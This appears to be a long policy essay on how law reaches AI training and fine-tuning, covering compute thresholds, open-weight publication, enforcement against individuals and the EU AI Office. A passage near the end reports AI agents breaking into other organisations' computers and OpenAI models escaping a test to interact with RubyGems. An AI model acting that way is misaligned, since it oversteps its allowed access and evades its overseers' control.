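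Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since it shows the longest lag of the four and is the only one based purely on users' preferences. But home models were gaining about 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with about 80 for frontier models, so the gap was narrowing.

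The lag may also be longer than it looks, because long answers need more memory. Epoch AI assumed that the model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time. Many of the best small models are "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer, and these can average 20,000 tokens. At that length, the model's record of the text takes up about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. The owner of one card would have to compress the record, accept slower answers or use a smaller model than those with the best scores.

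The data end in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, so they do not establish the lag for 2026 models. They do show that the lag depends mainly on which models companies decide to release. Home users got these models because companies spent millions of dollars training them and then gave them away. If companies stopped publishing models, home users could keep and fine-tune the ones they had, but would fall steadily further behind.

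### When a modifier takes on legal duties

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider under EU law only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning to remain outside the rules.

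The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, the same modification could have made someone a provider if they started from a large model but not from a small one. When modifiers cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

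A modifier who passes the threshold only has to document the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply too. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company cannot stay below 10²⁶ FLOP by dividing its training into stages. A hobbyist who spends an evening fine-tuning a published model that was already over the threshold does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves.

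An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for people who modify models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and new models made by fine-tuning one of these with enough compute. The final text set that amount at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified versions.

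The table compares these lines with the 95-minute run on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Line for a modifier | FLOP | Multiple of the home run | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 70,000 | 13 years |
| EU, one third of Llama 3.1 8B's compute | 2.4 × 10²³ | 500,000 | 92 years |
| EU, systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 million | 1,300 years |
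| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 60 million | 12,000 years |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 210 million | 38,000 years |

A single card is too slow to reach even the lowest threshold. The eight-card PC described earlier would have to run continuously for about 19 months to cross it, and its owner would still have no duties unless they released the resulting model in the EU as part of a commercial activity.

The proposed federal laws are less settled. The text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) counts money spent on fine-tuning and modification towards a developer's total AI spending, which matters only to companies near the $1 billion mark. According to a summary from the same office (2026), an Under Secretary would have 180 days to decide by rule which changes to a model are "substantial", and could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The summary mentions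 no power to lower them, so extending the Act to home modifiers would probably take new legislation.

The important question about the SAFE AI Act is whether it would make the original developer liable for harm done by someone else's fine-tuned version. The November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes duties for "frontier labs" but does not address modified copies. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. They could still change its definitions before introducing a bill.

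All of the existing lines rest on the weak assumption that a modification's compute is a fair guide to its importance. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and other institutions fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 worked solutions to difficult questions to produce s1-32B. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/350,000 of the compute used to train the original model. In Epoch AI's data, the original model scores 47% on GPQA-Diamond and s1-32B scores 59.6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from fine-tuning, because s1-32B also writes out longer workings for each question and the two scores may come from different testers. Still, the best models took a little over six months to improve that much in 2024. An RTX 5090 could perform as much computation as the fine-tuning run used in about a day and a half.

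A much lower compute threshold would not solve this problem. It would cover a huge number of harmless projects and still miss changes that involve almost no training, such as averaging the weights of two existing models.

### The dispute over publishing weights

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model. Since the law does not cover people who fine-tune at home, some campaigners want to hold the company that published the weights responsible. They mainly argue that publication is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can correct the fault or switch the model off for everyone. If the company has published the weights, it can take down the file, but copies remain on other people's computers and anyone who has one can share it.

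The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, follows this reasoning in a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause, so victims could claim compensation without proving that the model was defective. Its full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) classes releasing a frontier model, as well as developing and training it, as an abnormally dangerous activity. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole sum from any of them. A hobbyist who made the final modification would not be a frontier developer, so the publisher would presumably have to pay.

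Opponents reply that no company would publish on those terms. A developer that sells access to a model earns revenue to cover its risks, can watch for misuse and can cut off a customer. A publisher of free weights has none of these protections, yet would be liable for whatever strangers did with them. The Future of Life Institute's bill limits the burden by applying only to frontier models and catastrophic harm. But if the threshold for "frontier" were 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the bill would not cover the models people run at home, such as Qwen3-32B, which took about one fourteenth of that to train.

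This argument became a public dispute in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, largely out of concern about Chinese ones. Masnick (2026) recounts on the technology policy blog Techdirt that NVIDIA organised an open letter against the idea and much of the AI industry signed it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, which drew attention, and OpenAI and Google added their names within days.

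Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign the letter and said it did not want a ban. Masnick was unconvinced and argued that the restrictions Anthropic favoured would remove whatever made open models worth having. He also compared the campaign against Chinese models to the earlier one against TikTok, which he regards as a mix of vague security claims and hostility to China.

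Both sides had money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. These interests are a reason to judge the arguments by the evidence and give little weight to the number of signatures.

The evidence supports the claim that restricting only American publishers would achieve little. Epoch AI's data include 24 small open models from 2025, chosen because they were at or near the best for their size. American organisations made six of them, and three of those six were fine-tuned versions of Chinese or French models. A South Korean model and a Chinese one had the two highest scores on GPQA-Diamond. By October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. The institute, a conservative think tank, proposes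 legal protection (a "safe harbor") to encourage American companies to publish more.

The argument is less convincing for models that nobody has published yet. The weights already in circulation set a minimum for what people can do at home, and each stronger release permanently raises it. A government could therefore accept that existing models can't be recalled and still want to examine the next one. One way is for the publisher to fine-tune the model before release to find out how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and judged that even the altered version fell short of its own threshold for high risk. Such a test costs little compared with the original training run, and the publisher can still release the model if the result is reassuring.

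An American rule of this kind would delay home users' access to a capability only if an American company would otherwise have been the first to publish it. For the rule to have more effect, the government would also have to restrict foreign models, including copies Americans had already downloaded. It could not enforce that restriction without finding the people who had them.

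## Finding and punishing individuals

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. He had apparently sent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to a minor, and had explained in the chat that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and laptop. Prosecutors allege that he had installed the model on the laptop and added components that let it produce such images. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), an appeal court's ruling on one of the four charges, recounts these events.

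To enforce a law against any individual, an authority must learn of the act, link it to a person, prove it and impose a penalty worth the effort. Anderegg allegedly changed the model on a private computer, where nobody noticed. The investigation began only when a platform reported images that had passed through it.

### What an authority can see

| Stage | Training or fine-tuning in private | Publishing a model | Using its output to harm someone |
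|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of it | Almost no outside trace | The model's page is public | Victims, platforms and undercover officers report it |
| Linking it to a person | Easy once police have the computer, hard before | The host has account and login records | Platforms and payment firms have records |
| Proving it | Files and logs on the computer | Experts can test the published file | Messages and images, backed by the computer's contents |
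| Imposing a penalty | Few laws apply | Removal is quick, but punishment needs a law against publishing | Existing criminal law allows long sentences |

Electricity use is the most obvious outside sign of home training, but a poor one. A single RTX 5090 running all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, and an electric car can use nearly as much. The fine-tuning run described earlier used about 25 cents' worth of electricity, less than many people use in an evening of video games. Even a large installation is hard to identify from outside. In 2021, police near Birmingham, England, raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because of the heat it gave off, and found about 100 machines mining Bitcoin. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home.

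A hobbyist must usually download a model before modifying it, and the hosting site may keep a record of the download. But popular models have millions of downloads, and the record does not show what anyone did with the file afterwards. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) notes that AI companies receive no data from a model that runs on a home computer. It adds that the EU based its copyright rules on the assumption that most sharing would happen on a few large platforms.

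Publishing a model is much easier to detect, because the publisher wants people to find it. The host has at least the publisher's email address and the internet addresses they logged in from. But an internet address identifies a connection, which several people may share. In 2003 the American record industry accused Sarah Ward, a 66-year-old sculptor, of sharing songs through a program that did not run on her Macintosh, and had to drop its lawsuit against her.

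It would be harder to prove that someone broke a law based on training compute than that they possessed a certain file or sent a certain message. An investigator cannot tell from a finished model's weights alone how many FLOP were used to train it. They can count the parameters, but to calculate the FLOP they also need the number of training tokens, which appears only in training logs or in whatever the developer has published. Without the logs, a prosecutor would have to estimate the number of tokens from the model's performance, and the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

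### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in a 1968 essay, *Crime and Punishment*. A person with income *Y* who gains *G* from an offence, and pays a fine *F* with probability *p*, has an expected utility of:

p × U(Y + G − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y + G)

A person breaks the law if the expected utility of doing so is greater than U(Y), the utility of obeying it. Someone indifferent to risk therefore offends if G > p × F, where G is the gain from offending, p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment. The law deters them only if p × F is at least as large as G.

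Suppose a law required a permit for some kind of home fine-tuning, and 100,000 people a year did it without one. Each values the result at $500, and the fine is $10,000. If the authority catches 100 of them, the chance of a fine is 0.1% and the expected penalty is $10, which deters almost nobody. To raise the expected penalty to $500, the authority would have to catch 5,000 people a year or increase the fine to $500,000. At $50,000 per investigation, 5,000 cases would cost $250 million. The cost would fall once people started to comply, because catching the same share of fewer offenders takes fewer investigations, but the authority would have to spend heavily before anyone believed the threat.

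Increasing a fine costs the government little and investigations are expensive, so the cheapest policy in Becker's model is often to catch few people and punish them severely. But hardly anyone could pay $500,000. Raising a fine above what a person owns adds no deterrence, so the government would have to use prison to punish people more severely, and judges and voters are unlikely to accept prison for a missing permit.

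The other difficulty is that people respond much more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida around their eighteenth birthday, when they become liable to much harsher adult sentences. The odds of offending fell by about 2%, and the data ruled out a fall of 11% or more. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied what happened when the Argentine government posted police outside every Jewish institution in Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack in 1994. Sentences did not change, but car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no fall even one or two blocks away.

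A 2014 review by the US National Research Council reached the same general conclusion, that certainty of punishment deters more reliably than severity. A Hawaii programme that gave people on probation a short, certain jail term for every breach had excellent results in its first trial, but a later trial at four sites on the US mainland found no overall reduction in arrests. Most of this research concerns street crime, and people who train models may weigh risks more carefully than street criminals do. Even so, a large fine that almost nobody pays is unlikely to change what hobbyists do at home.

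### Enforcement through intermediaries

Intermediaries are businesses that others depend on and that a regulator can reach. There are few of them, so enforcing the law through them is cheaper. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model and close the uploader's account. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can do the same for training software. A cloud provider knows who rented its chips, for how long and with which payment card, though not necessarily what they trained. Payment firms can stop a site from earning money, which can make it change its rules for every user.

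Lawmakers usually regulate intermediaries by making their protection from liability conditional. A host is not responsible for what users upload as long as it removes illegal material once it knows about it. Some governments also require platforms to report users. British regulations that came into force in 2026 require certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child abuse material they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, a November 2026 government announcement from DCMS, adds a duty to remove users as soon as they share such material.

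Several removals left copies in circulation. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, published a language model that he had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and a copy remained available on the Internet Archive. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta had GitHub take down a program for downloading the leaked files, but the files continued to circulate on a file-sharing network. When the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, another account on the same site hosted a replacement.

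The largest removal so far came in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processor and from new laws. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models imitating specific people, almost all of them women, with close to 15 million downloads in total. Most were on Civitai. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them.

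The 5,000 models that reappeared are a small part of the total, so the ban probably made them harder for a casual user to find. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied a similar measure against film piracy, court orders that required British internet providers to block piracy sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, because people switched to other piracy sites. After the providers blocked 19 major sites in 2013, the affected users' visits to legal streaming sites rose by 12%. Removing models is likewise likely to reduce casual use if most of the large hosts take part, but would probably achieve little if only one did.

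### The lawsuits against file sharers

The best-documented attempt to punish large numbers of people for what they did on home computers is the American record industry's campaign against music sharing. Its trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, filed its first 261 lawsuits in September 2003. When it announced the end of the campaign in December 2008, it had sued, settled with or threatened about 35,000 people, most of whom paid $3,000 to $5,000.

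File sharers were easy to detect because their programs displayed each user's collection to everyone else on the network. Linking a collection to a person was harder. The industry first used a quick form of subpoena to get names from internet providers, but Verizon resisted, and in December 2003 an appeal court ruled that the procedure did not apply to these requests. After that, the industry had to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order the provider to identify them.

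The lawsuits quickly changed what people told pollsters. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. A study in the *Journal of Law and Economics* avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 users actually shared over a year. It found that people shared fewer files after the legal threats, with heavy and light sharers reacting differently, but that plenty of music remained available. The measurement company BigChampagne counted about four million people on file-sharing networks at any one time in autumn 2003 and about nine million two years later. That count was worldwide, so it includes many people who had no reason to fear an American lawsuit.

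Becker's formula may explain why the effect did not last. The industry pursued about 7,000 people a year. Pew's lower figure corresponds to about 18 million American downloaders, so each had about a one in 2,600 chance of being sued in a given year. At $4,000 per settlement, the expected cost of sharing music was about $1.50 a year, much less than the price of an album.

Very large awards did not make up for the low odds of being caught. In 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother of four from Minnesota, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. The final award was $222,000, which she said she could not pay. The record companies got very little money from the case, and it brought them a lot of bad publicity.

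A Swedish law provides a cleaner test. From April 2009, it made it easier for copyright owners to learn who was behind an internet address. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the first six months. The effects then disappeared almost completely, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement. People apparently changed their behaviour because they thought the risk had gone up, then returned to their old habits when few cases followed.

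When the American campaign ended, the industry said it would work through internet providers, which could warn far more people than the industry could sue. In the following decade, cheap streaming services gave people much less reason to copy music illegally, and like the warnings, they didn't depend on punishing individuals.

### Export controls on encryption

The encryption dispute of the 1990s is closer to AI training in that the US government was trying to control software itself. Strong encryption counted as a weapon under American export rules, and exporting it without a license was punishable by up to ten years in prison.

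Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in 1991. Within days, copies had spread abroad over the internet. The authorities knew he had written the program, since his name was on it, but it was much less clear that he had exported it. He had given it to acquaintances, who put it on American servers, and foreigners had copied it from there. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as books, which they could lawfully export because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

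Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he would need a license to publish an encryption method he had invented. A federal court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, so that decision never became binding precedent. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. Bernstein's case ended a few years later without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

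The controls did work on companies, which had offices, sales contracts and future licenses to lose. Netscape, Microsoft and others sold foreign customers versions of their software with encryption weak enough for a determined attacker to break. Complying put these companies at a disadvantage, because foreign buyers could choose products made elsewhere. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

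Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, just as they can copy encryption software, but courts might not treat weights as speech in the same way. Central to Bernstein's argument was that programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. A court would also have to decide whether the government may regulate training, which is a separate question from whether it may regulate publishing the weights.

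### Files for printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, posted the plans for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded their removal under the same export rules it had once applied to encryption. Wilson complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay and stayed there. Litigation over whether Wilson could repost the files continued for years but had little effect on whether people could find them.

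Authorities have had more success against people who print guns, at least in countries where owning one is a serious crime. Yoshitomo Imura, a Japanese college employee, received a two-year sentence in 2014 after posting videos of his printed guns online. In 2017, London police searching a student's flat for drugs found parts of a printed gun. The student, Tendai Muswere, went to prison for three years, in what police described as the first British conviction of its kind. Police did not need a way to monitor 3D printers in either case.

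In the United States, most people may legally make a gun for their own use, so officials usually learn of a home-made gun when police recover it in another investigation. Police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Most came from kits of nearly finished parts, and some came from 3D printers. A 2022 federal rule required sellers of many kits to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. Polymer80, the best-known seller, closed in 2024 after a series of lawsuits. The government could act against kits because identifiable companies sold them, whereas individuals share designs for printed guns freely with each other.

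### The UK offence for AI image generators

British law already prohibits making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but until recently it did not cover the AI models people use to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law to these models by making it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

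The definition avoids most of the problems of a law based on compute. It depends on what the maker designed or adapted the model to do, so it covers an 84-megabyte adapter made in an evening as well as a large model. Possessing such a model is an offence, so a prosecutor need not show that the defendant generated any images. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also protects internet companies that unknowingly store such a file for a user, if they remove it promptly once they know. It extends to acts abroad by British nationals and British companies.

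A government factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders train ordinary models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and that some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered one anonymous page linking to models that imitated 128 victims. On general-purpose models, the factsheet states, "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." The difficult cases will probably involve models adapted for legal pornography that also produce illegal images. Prosecutors would then have to prove the model's purpose from training data, advertisements or messages.

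The offence took longer to come into force than the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as a whole. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police, describes an initial group of provisions that took effect before the rest. In late August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed the Act's section on image generators as "prospective", meaning not in force, so nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on similar offences for "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

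Past cases under older British law give a better idea of how new ones will arise. In October 2024 Hugh Nelson, aged 27, received an 18-year sentence. According to ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI*, he took commissions in online chatrooms for child abuse images made with AI software, and his other crimes included encouraging the rape of a child. The IWF's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* reports that he earned about £5,000 in 18 months. Police caught him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer.

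Other cases began with wider inquiries. The National Crime Agency's *Man who stockpiled over 43,000 indecent images of children sentenced* describes a collection that included AI-generated material and led to a sentence of three and a half years. The agency's *Man sentenced for running multiple online child abuse chat groups* describes groups whose members shared AI images among other material. Once investigators have seized a computer in such an inquiry, they can also search it for models, so the new offence will probably appear most often as an extra charge.

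The Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect that the devices hold abuse material. A scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the files with a police database of known images, so it would not detect newly generated images and presumably would not detect a model file either. An officer would need some other reason to examine the device more closely.

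American law is weaker here. In the Anderegg case, the trial court dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in August 2026. As Lee explains, the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home, and later allowed an exception for images of real children. In 2002 it rejected the government's arguments for banning images that depict no real child. The prosecution conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no real child, so the appeal court considered itself bound by these rulings. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand.

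Gullon-Scott (2026) notes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the United Kingdom has no real counterpart to these constitutional limits. Calvert (2026) wants the US Supreme Court to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. Until it does, an American ban on possessing a model could face a similar objection if the model produced only images of imaginary children.

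### Why some of these efforts worked

Governments enforced laws against people at home most reliably when the offence was narrow and almost everyone condemned it. Public condemnation helps at every stage of enforcement. Victims and strangers report abuse images, platforms search for them without waiting for a court order, and judges impose sentences long enough to justify months of police work. In the file-sharing cases, tens of millions of people did not think they were doing anything wrong, and an internet provider went to court to keep its customers' names private. Encryption had supporters in universities and large companies, who helped Zimmermann and Bernstein resist the government.

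A private act can go undetected even when people condemn it. Investigators found Muswere's gun during a drugs search, and Nelson exposed himself by looking for customers. Someone who adapts a model, uses it only at home and never attracts police attention for anything else may well escape. Convictions therefore show that the authorities can punish people who draw attention to themselves, but not what share of offenders those people make up.

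The available figures do not suggest that the convictions have reduced the problem. The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Better tools and more searching could account for some of the increase, and there might have been even more images without the prosecutions.

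Intermediaries can act even when the law is unclear, as Civitai's payment processor did, and one decision can affect thousands of users. They are most willing to act when the material would embarrass them. A hosting site has little reason to check whether the maker of a harmless chatbot filed the right form.

A duty on hobbyists to register or report their training would therefore be much harder to enforce than the British offence. Most people would see nothing wrong with the training itself, there would be no victim to complain, and police would rarely find the evidence while investigating something else. Routine checks of home computers would require new surveillance powers. An authority could still enforce the duty against people who published their models under their own names, but they are the most likely to have complied.

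## How a law reaches a model trained abroad

A company that trains a large model abroad is usually easier to identify than a hobbyist, because it puts its name on the model and looks for customers. But its offices, computers and bank accounts may all be in a country whose government has no interest in the breach. International law lets a state make rules about some conduct abroad, but its officials can search premises, seize property or arrest people only on its own territory, unless another state agrees to help. A legislature can therefore extend a law to a foreign developer by wording it broadly, but the state will find it much harder to collect a fine.

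### What can connect a developer to a law

| Connection | Example | How a developer could escape | Cost of escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where training happens | A permit for data centres that run large training jobs | Train in another country | Moving or renting chips |
| Where the developer is based | The US ban on bribery by American companies abroad | Move the company, or train through a foreign one | New management, ownership and tax arrangements |
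| Where people buy or use the model | EU AI Act | Stop supplying that market | All profit from the market |
| Where harm occurs | Compensation claims, competition law | Keep assets away from the victims' courts | Few or no operations there |

A law that applies based on where a model was trained is the easiest to avoid. Suppose that each year a law costs a company €50 million to obey, and training in a neighbouring country would cost an extra €20 million. If the law covers only training within the country, the company saves €30 million by moving. If it covers every model sold there, moving saves nothing, because the company has the same duties wherever it trains. It could avoid them only by stopping sales there, which makes no sense if those sales bring in €500 million a year in profit. The actual cost of moving a training run may differ from this example. Copyright is the main existing law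 that can be avoided by moving, because it mostly depends on where the copying took place.

The same problem arises inside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but their largest data-centre projects include sites in Texas and Indiana. A Californian law that covered only training done in California would miss much of the training that Californian companies do.

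Market rules normally take effect only when a model reaches customers, which is too late if the danger arises during training. Their force also depends on the size of the market. A developer that earns €2 million a year in a country would withdraw its product rather than spend €50 million on compliance.

Competition law has long used rules based on harm. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's jurisdiction over producers in Finland, Sweden, Canada and the United States, all then outside the Community, because they had carried out a price-fixing agreement when selling to European customers. But such claims usually come after the damage, and the claimant has to prove what caused it.

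### The EU AI Act, step by step

A company in Singapore with no office in Europe might train a chatbot model in Malaysia with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). It does not matter where the model was trained. The London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes the Act's effect outside the EU as broad, but considers many of the issues that matter most to providers unclear.

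The next step is to establish whether the company has placed the model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, including offering the model through a website, an app store or a cloud service, and uploading it to a public site for download. If the Singapore company lets Europeans use its chatbot, even for free, it is covered.

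The company could instead keep the model out of Europe. Meta has partly done this with Llama 4, whose terms don't give individuals and companies based in the EU the right to use its image-reading models. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another business builds the model into a product it sells there, that business becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

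Once the company plans a European release, the Act can affect how it trains the model in Malaysia. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The company would have to assess and reduce risks during training, months before it has a European customer.

Before releasing the model, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 54. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must resign and inform the Office if it thinks the company is breaking the Act. However, the fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, so the representative gives the Office someone to contact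 but does not guarantee that a fine will be paid.

Developers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model has systemic risk. The Singapore company would still need one, because its model is above the systemic-risk threshold. A foreign developer of a smaller open model would not, so the Act may leave the Office without a contact for the developers who are hardest to find.

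The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

For most companies, losing the EU market would be worse than the fine. If the Singapore company earned €2 billion a year worldwide, 20% of it in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% would be €60 million, while its EU revenue would be €400 million. A very profitable company might pay the fine and keep selling the model, but it could not do that if the Office took the model off the market.

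### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for foreign providers, writes that the Office now expects companies to have appointed one.

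The Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter to the European Council from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission had announced no fines or removals by late November.

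These cases show that the Office can get answers from American companies that sell in Europe, but that it depends heavily on what the companies choose to report. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The open letter complains that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute a company has used.

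A slow investigation does not necessarily let a foreign company escape a fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to any person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and it does not mention where the training takes place. Read literally, it would cover the Singapore company if the company used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it had no customers in California. The US Constitution makes such a broad reading hard to enforce.

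One limit is the jurisdiction of state courts. A state court can hear a case against a company based in the state, or against one that has deliberately done business there if the case relates to that business. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against the British manufacturer of a metal-cutting machine. The manufacturer sold its machines through an American distributor but had not aimed its business at New Jersey in particular. California's courts could probably hear a case against a foreign developer with paying customers in the state, but a developer that only posted a model on a website open to the whole world would have a much better defence.

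The other limit comes from the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states and with foreign countries. Courts read it as also preventing states from discriminating against trade from elsewhere or burdening it excessively. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it in practice controls business elsewhere.

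That decision supports a state that sets conditions for selling a model to its residents, but it gives less support to regulating training by a company with no connection to the state. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork ban from an Illinois law it had struck down in 1982, which let a state official block takeover offers to shareholders in other states. Applying SB 53 to a developer that neither worked nor sold anything in California would look more like the Illinois law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce.

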